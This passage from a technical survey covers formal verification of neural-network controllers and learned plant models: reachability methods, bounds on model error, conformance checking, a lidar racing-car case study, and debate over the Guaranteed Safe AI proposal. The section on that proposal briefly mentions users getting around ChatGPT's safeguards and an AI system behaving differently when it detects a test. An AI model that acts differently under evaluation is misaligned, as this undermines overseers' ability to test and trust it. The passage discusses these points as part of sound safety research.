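The controllers in these proofs are far smaller than the networks that verifiers can analyse without a plant. The quadrotor's network has about 9,300 weights and biases, and the image classifier VGG16 has roughly 15,000 times as many. No controller in the 2026 competition has more than 12 inputs, while one that reads a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000. In the taxiing studies, a second network had to replace the camera before the analysis could begin. Sasaki and colleagues would like future benchmarks to include larger networks and more complex plants.

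## Learned plant models and the gap between model and machine

The competition's benchmarks come with equations for the plant, but some machines have no usable equations. When a robot pushes a T-shaped block across a table, the block's motion depends on the friction under every part of it and on where the pusher touches it. Instead of writing equations for this, engineers can record many pushes and train a network to predict the motion. A proof about the control loop then depends on how well the learned model matches the real machine.

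### Networks as plant models

A discrete-time network model predicts the next state from the current state and command:

xₖ₊₁ = N(xₖ, uₖ).

Each step of a learned plant model is one pass through a network, so a network verifier can bound the output without solving a differential equation. However, exact propagation may split the reachable set into more pieces at every step.

Some models are recurrent networks, which feed part of their output into their next evaluation, so the analysis has to include this memory in the state. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) stores the reachable sets as hybrid zonotopes, which are zonotopes with linear constraints and some coefficients that can only be −1 or 1. One hybrid zonotope can hold all the pieces that the ReLUs create, but its description grows in proportion to the number of unstable ReLUs.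 To limit this growth, the program encloses the graphs of some unstable ReLUs in triangles, choosing those with the smallest estimated effect on the result. Doing this for every unstable ReLU tends to make the sets too large.

A neural ordinary differential equation uses the network as the right-hand side of a differential equation:

x′ = N(x, u).

A numerical solver integrates the learned network N, so the model can predict the state at any time. To compute reachable sets, a program can enclose all the states the plant may visit during a short time step and bound N over that enclosure by a linear function plus an error. The program then integrates the linear function as usual and treats the error as a disturbance.

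For example, suppose the learned model is x′ = N(x), where the network N(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) always outputs −x. A state that starts between −1 and 1 is then within 0.007 of zero after 5 seconds. If the program uses only interval bounds on N, the computed set grows to about ±148 in that time. If it encloses each ReLU between parallel lines and updates them often enough, the set shrinks to about ±0.08.

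*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that reachability for neural differential equations can be hard even with five state variables. The theorem covers piecewise linear networks solved by a particular step-by-step scheme, where the problem is to decide whether a trajectory enters a convex target set within T steps. This problem is NP-complete if T is no larger than the length of the problem statement. If T is written in binary, so that 20 digits can stand for a million steps, it is NEXP-complete, and no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case. Without a limit on steps, it is undecidable. The paper concludes that exact verifiers slow down over long integration times because of the problem itself, not poor solvers. These are worst-case results, so a particular model may be much easier to verify.

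### Two networks in one loop

The earlier loop that halves its state shows how the errors of two networks combine. Its controller commands −0.5x and its plant computes x + u. Suppose a perfectly trained plant network computes the same sum as

ReLU(x + u) − ReLU(−x − u),

and the program encloses each ReLU between parallel lines. If only the controller is a network, the computed set shrinks to 0.75 times its width at each step. The factor is the same if only the plant is a network. If both are networks, the factor is 1.125, so the computed set grows. Each network makes the bound 1.5 times too large, and these factors multiply. After ten steps, the bound is 3.2, although the true value is 0.001.

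A learned plant model also loses exact structure. In the cruise-control equations, p′ = v holds exactly and adds no approximation error of its own. If a network learns this relation from data, the reachability analysis has to bound that network like any other.

Shen and Chou built DiffReach for loops in which the plant, the controller or both are networks. It stores each set as a linear Taylor model, c + Az plus a remainder interval I. To pass the set through a network N, it bounds N(c + Az + r) for all z and all r in I, and requires the upper and lower bounds to have the same slope. The result is another linear Taylor model in z, which preserves the dependence between the state and the command. On an untrained plant network with three layers of 96 neurons, DiffReach was about 100 times as fast as an existing implementation of CROWN over ten steps. CROWN's sets were slightly tighter because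 it bounds all the steps jointly.

They also tested larger systems over 100 steps and compared the computed widths with those from 100,000 sampled trajectories. Sampling underestimates the true width, so the ratios in the table may exaggerate the error.

| System | State variables | Computed width / sampled width | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six coupled quadrotors, positions | 72 | 1.37 on average | 0.20 |
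| Ten-joint arm, position of its tip | 40 | 1.75 and 1.96 | 0.05 |
| The same arm, starting set in 512 parts | 40 | 1.53 and 1.44 | 0.39 |

The learned plant models in their other experiments have far fewer variables, five for the block-pushing task and three for planning a quadrotor's path. The 72-variable result is therefore weak evidence about learned plants of that size.

DiffReach is differentiable, which means that a training program can calculate how each weight affects the size of the reachable sets. Shen and Chou add a penalty to the usual prediction error:

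loss = prediction error + λ·log(1 + V),

where V is the total width of the computed sets over all steps and variables, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Training starts with one-step predictions and gradually lengthens the horizon. The resulting models predict almost as well as ordinary ones and have much tighter reachable sets.

The same program can help a robot plan. The planner samples many command sequences, computes a reachable set for each, and penalises sequences whose sets are unsafe or too large. A penalty doesn't guarantee that the chosen plan is safe, so the plan's reachable set still has to be checked. In simulations with large disturbances, this planner succeeded more often than one that used ordinary models and no reachable sets. It also made about ten plans a second on a real robot arm that pushed the T-shaped block, but that test was only qualitative.

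### Model error as a disturbance

Shen and Chou state that their guarantees apply to the learned dynamics. To extend such a guarantee to the real plant, an analyst needs a bound ε on the model's error:

xₖ₊₁ = N(xₖ, uₖ) + eₖ, with |eₖ| ≤ ε.

The reachability program treats eₖ as another disturbance and enlarges the set by ε at every step. If the loop multiplies each deviation by a factor a per step, the errors after k steps add up to at most

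ε(1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ⁻¹).

For the loop that halves its state, the accumulated error never exceeds 2ε. With a = 1.1, it can reach about 1,160ε after 50 steps, so an error of one millimetre per step could move the state by more than a metre.

Julian and Kochenderfer measured how much model error a proof could tolerate. For the underpowered car, the proof held for disturbances up to a quarter of the engine's maximum force. In simulations where the disturbance always opposed the engine, the car still reached the goal with disturbances almost twice as large. Over-approximation accounts for at least part of that gap. Random disturbances had no visible effect at any level, so a tester who used only those could have concluded that model error was harmless.

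In the aircraft study, the main uncertainty is the pilot. The analysis covers the 40 seconds before the aircraft meet and uses 3.65 million cells. The proof assumes that the pilot accelerates at no more than a third of gravitational acceleration, and it fails if that limit is raised to half.

The proof also fails if the pilot may react up to three seconds late. Suppose the aircraft is climbing slightly below the intruder and the system advises a descent. A slow pilot may keep climbing and end up above the intruder, so the system reverses its advice. The pilot may then start to follow the old advice and descend back towards the intruder. Julian and Kochenderfer restored the proof by preventing the system from reversing its advice more than once.

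### Why data alone can't bound the error

A measured error says nothing about states that nobody measured unless the analyst makes a further assumption. One option is to assume a Lipschitz constant L for the error, which limits how much it can change between nearby states and commands. If every possible case lies within a distance δ of a measured one, the error is at most

(largest measured error) + Lδ.

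A learned model's error is at most the largest measured error plus Lδ, where L is the error's Lipschitz constant and every point is within δ of a measurement. If the largest measured error is 0.02, L is 1 and δ is 0.05, the bound is 0.07. The trained network's Lipschitz constant can be computed, but the real plant's has to come from physical knowledge. The Lipschitz assumption can also fail, for example when a pusher hits a block and the block's speed changes almost instantly. Covering six state variables and one command with a grid of ten points per axis takes ten million measurements.

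Conformal prediction replaces the Lipschitz constant with a statistical assumption. Suppose an engineer has recorded 999 prediction errors, and the next error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000. The 990th smallest recorded error then bounds the next one with probability at least 99%. Shen and Chou suggest this method for adding model error to their sets, but they don't apply it in their experiments.

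If the bound for each step holds with 99% probability, the chance that at least one error exceeds it over 50 steps could be as high as 50%. The engineer could instead record the largest error in each of 99 complete runs. The highest of these values bounds every error in the next run with at least 99% probability, provided the new run is comparable to the recorded ones. A planner can break this assumption by choosing states that look good in the model because the model is wrong there.

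### Conformance checking

Conformance checking compares the model's reachable sets with measurements of the real system. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) calls a model reachset-conformant if its reachable set contains the real system's reachable set at every time step of every possible test case. This is the condition needed to transfer a safety proof from the model to the system. A finite number of measurements can disprove conformance but can't prove it.

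To find such a model, engineers can first build one without disturbances, from physics or data, and then add an uncertainty set sized so that the reachable sets contain all the measurements. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) proposes a sequential procedure of this kind.

Suppose the model is xₖ₊₁ = xₖ/2 + wₖ, with |wₖ| ≤ ω, and a test that starts at 4 gives the measurements 2.1, 0.9 and 0.6. The model's reachable sets are

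2 ± ω, 1 ± 1.5ω and 0.5 ± 1.75ω.

They contain all three measurements if ω is at least 0.1.

*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) compares reachset conformance with stricter requirements. Trace conformance requires a single trajectory of the model to reproduce the whole measurement series. In the example, getting from 2.1 to 0.9 takes a disturbance of −0.15, so ω must be at least 0.15. Simulation conformance requires the model to reproduce each measured transition between states, which here gives the same minimum ω. Reachset conformance is enough to prove that the system avoids unsafe states, and it allows a smaller disturbance. A proof about the order of events along a trajectory needs a stricter form of conformance.

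An algorithm that over-approximates may compute sets that contain a measurement the model's true reachable set misses. The later safety proof then has to use the same algorithm or one that gives larger sets, because a more precise algorithm could exclude behaviour that engineers have already observed.

### Cameras, lidar and the racing car

If the controller uses a camera or lidar, the analysis also needs a model of how the plant's state determines the sensor's readings. No simple equation turns an aircraft's position into the pixels of a camera image, so the taxiing studies replaced the camera with a second network or assumed bounds on the position estimate's error. Their proofs depend on how well these substitutes match real images.

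A lidar in a plain hallway is easier to model. If a wall is a distance d away and a ray makes an angle φ with the shortest line to it, the reading is d/cos φ. For a wall 0.75 metres away, turning the car by one degree changes the reading by about 0.1 millimetres if the ray points straight at the wall, but by nearly half a metre if φ = 80°. Near a corner, a small change in position can also make a ray hit a different wall, and the analysis has to follow each case separately.

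In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) tested the method on a small racing car that uses lidar to steer through a square hallway. The car's networks had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons each and learned to steer through reinforcement learning in simulation. The car started anywhere in a strip 20 centimetres wide and drove for 7 seconds at up to 2.4 metres per second. It had to stay at least 30 centimetres from the walls.

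Ivanov and colleagues used their tool Verisig to prove the requirement for seven of twelve networks that read 21 lidar rays. Verisig divided the starting strip into 40 or 100 parts and took 1 to 2.5 hours for each part. Analysing the network took only about a tenth of this time, so the car and its sensor were the main difficulty. With 41 rays, Verisig nearly finished the proof for one network, but 2 of the 100 parts ran for more than 24 hours. It completed no proof with 61 rays, which is still far fewer than the full sensor's 1,081.

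They then drove the real car in a hallway of the same dimensions, first with most reflective surfaces covered and then with them uncovered. Each network, trained with either DDPG or TD3, made ten runs in each setting. A run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall.

| Training algorithm, neurons per layer | Networks proved safe | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, hallway unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|
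| DDPG, 64 | 2 of 3 | 28 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| DDPG, 128 | 0 of 3 | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| TD3, 64 | 3 of 3 | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| TD3, 128 | 2 of 3 | 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 |

One of the verified networks crashed in all ten runs in the unmodified hallway. When a lidar ray bounced off a reflective surface, the sensor reported open space. The proof remained correct for the lidar model, but that model doesn't include such faults.

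Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification was strongly correlated with safe behaviour when the surfaces were covered, but the individual results support a weaker conclusion. The verified networks were safe in 64 of 70 runs and the others in 45 of 50, or about 90% in both cases. This suggests that the model fits the covered hallway fairly well, but it doesn't show that verified networks are safer than the others.

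The effort needed for a proof may be more informative. Five networks needed only 40 parts, and each was safe in nine of ten runs in the unmodified hallway. Two networks needed 100 parts, and one was safe in two of its runs and the other in none. But the first five were trained with TD3 and the other two with DDPG, so the training algorithm could explain the difference.

Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the failures in simulation by removing five rays near the corner, but they couldn't train a network to cope with the missing rays. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes such reflections as adversarial noise. An analyst could add them to the model as a disturbance that removes any five rays. With 21 rays, there are 20,349 possible combinations in each control period, and the car would have to be safe in all of them.

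### Rounding errors and bugs

Errors in the verification software can also invalidate a proof. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.7 gives 0.7999999999999999. A program that uses this number as an upper bound excludes the state 0.8. Rigorous programs avoid this with outward rounding, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

Rounding can also make the controller's commands differ slightly from those the verifier analysed. The controller's chip rounds after every operation, so the result can depend on the order in which it adds numbers. An analyst can model the difference as a small disturbance on the command. This is harder if the network chooses between discrete actions, because a tiny error can change the choice when two scores are nearly equal.

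Solvers also use numerical tolerances. When Julian and Kochenderfer analysed the underpowered car, Reluplex wrongly reported three actions as possible in cells where the network chooses them only just outside the boundary. Reducing the tolerance removed these errors, which were harmless because they only enlarged the reachable set. A missing action could make the proof wrong.

Programming errors may be a greater danger than rounding errors. Qian and Platzer's checker exposed bugs in established tools, and most entrants in the 2026 network-verification competition received penalties for wrong answers. An easier safeguard is to simulate many trajectories and check that the computed sets contain them. Xie and Alanwar did this at every step for all their certified sets and found no violations. Such a test can reveal a bug but can't show that there are none. A checker gives stronger evidence because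 it examines the proof itself, and it can be much simpler than the program that produced the proof.

### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Some researchers want to extend this kind of proof to AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes three components: a world model that describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the AI meets the specification in the world model. In reachability analysis, these correspond to the plant model, the unsafe set and the reachability program.

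Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't provide enough assurance for powerful AI systems. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also behave differently when it detects a test. They compare AI with bridges in the 1870s, about a quarter of which collapsed within a decade, before engineers had a better theory of structures.

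"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety each would provide. A trained black-box simulator, such as a learned plant model, is at level 1. A model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3, and one formally verified as a sound abstraction of physical laws is at level 4.

An obvious objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies:

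- A world model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with a probability of at most ε per step, a proof over n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.
- An AI system that could reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans would itself show that sufficiently accurate models are possible.
- Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit.

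The first reply requires knowing ε, which can't be determined from data without further assumptions. Even if ε is one in a thousand, the guarantee falls to 37% after 1,000 steps. The second overlooks that a safety proof has to cover everything that could happen, while a plan needs accurate predictions only for the course of events it aims for. The third is correct, but the racing car's lidar model was also explicit, and the car still crashed when controlled by networks that had been proved safe.

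In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that some proposals would require biological models far beyond current science. He compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and notes that the function of much human RNA is still unknown. He supports using AI to write formally verified software, but not as a substitute for other AI safety work. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply defending the proposal, names this talk as one of the two most substantive critiques. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves acknowledge that even perfect physics wouldn't be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

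People are also hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring safety for all of them, as reachability analysis does with a disturbance. In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reader asks how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Even in the aircraft study, which described the pilot by little more than a range of accelerations, widening that range from a third to half of gravity made it impossible to prove safety. A set wide enough to contain everything people might do could make it impossible to prove anything useful.

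The specification may be as hard to write as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that specifying that a robot must avoid collisions is routine, but specifying that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest narrower specifications for particular uses, such as a limit on how dangerous the molecules proposed by a medical research system may be. This is more practical but gives up some of the generality that makes the proposal attractive.

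Critics have also accused the proposal's advocates of promising a zero failure rate. Martinez Suñe replies that the specification can limit the probability of harm, so the approach doesn't depend on ruling out every failure. Such a limit is easier to meet, but proving that a system meets it requires a world model with reliable probabilities.
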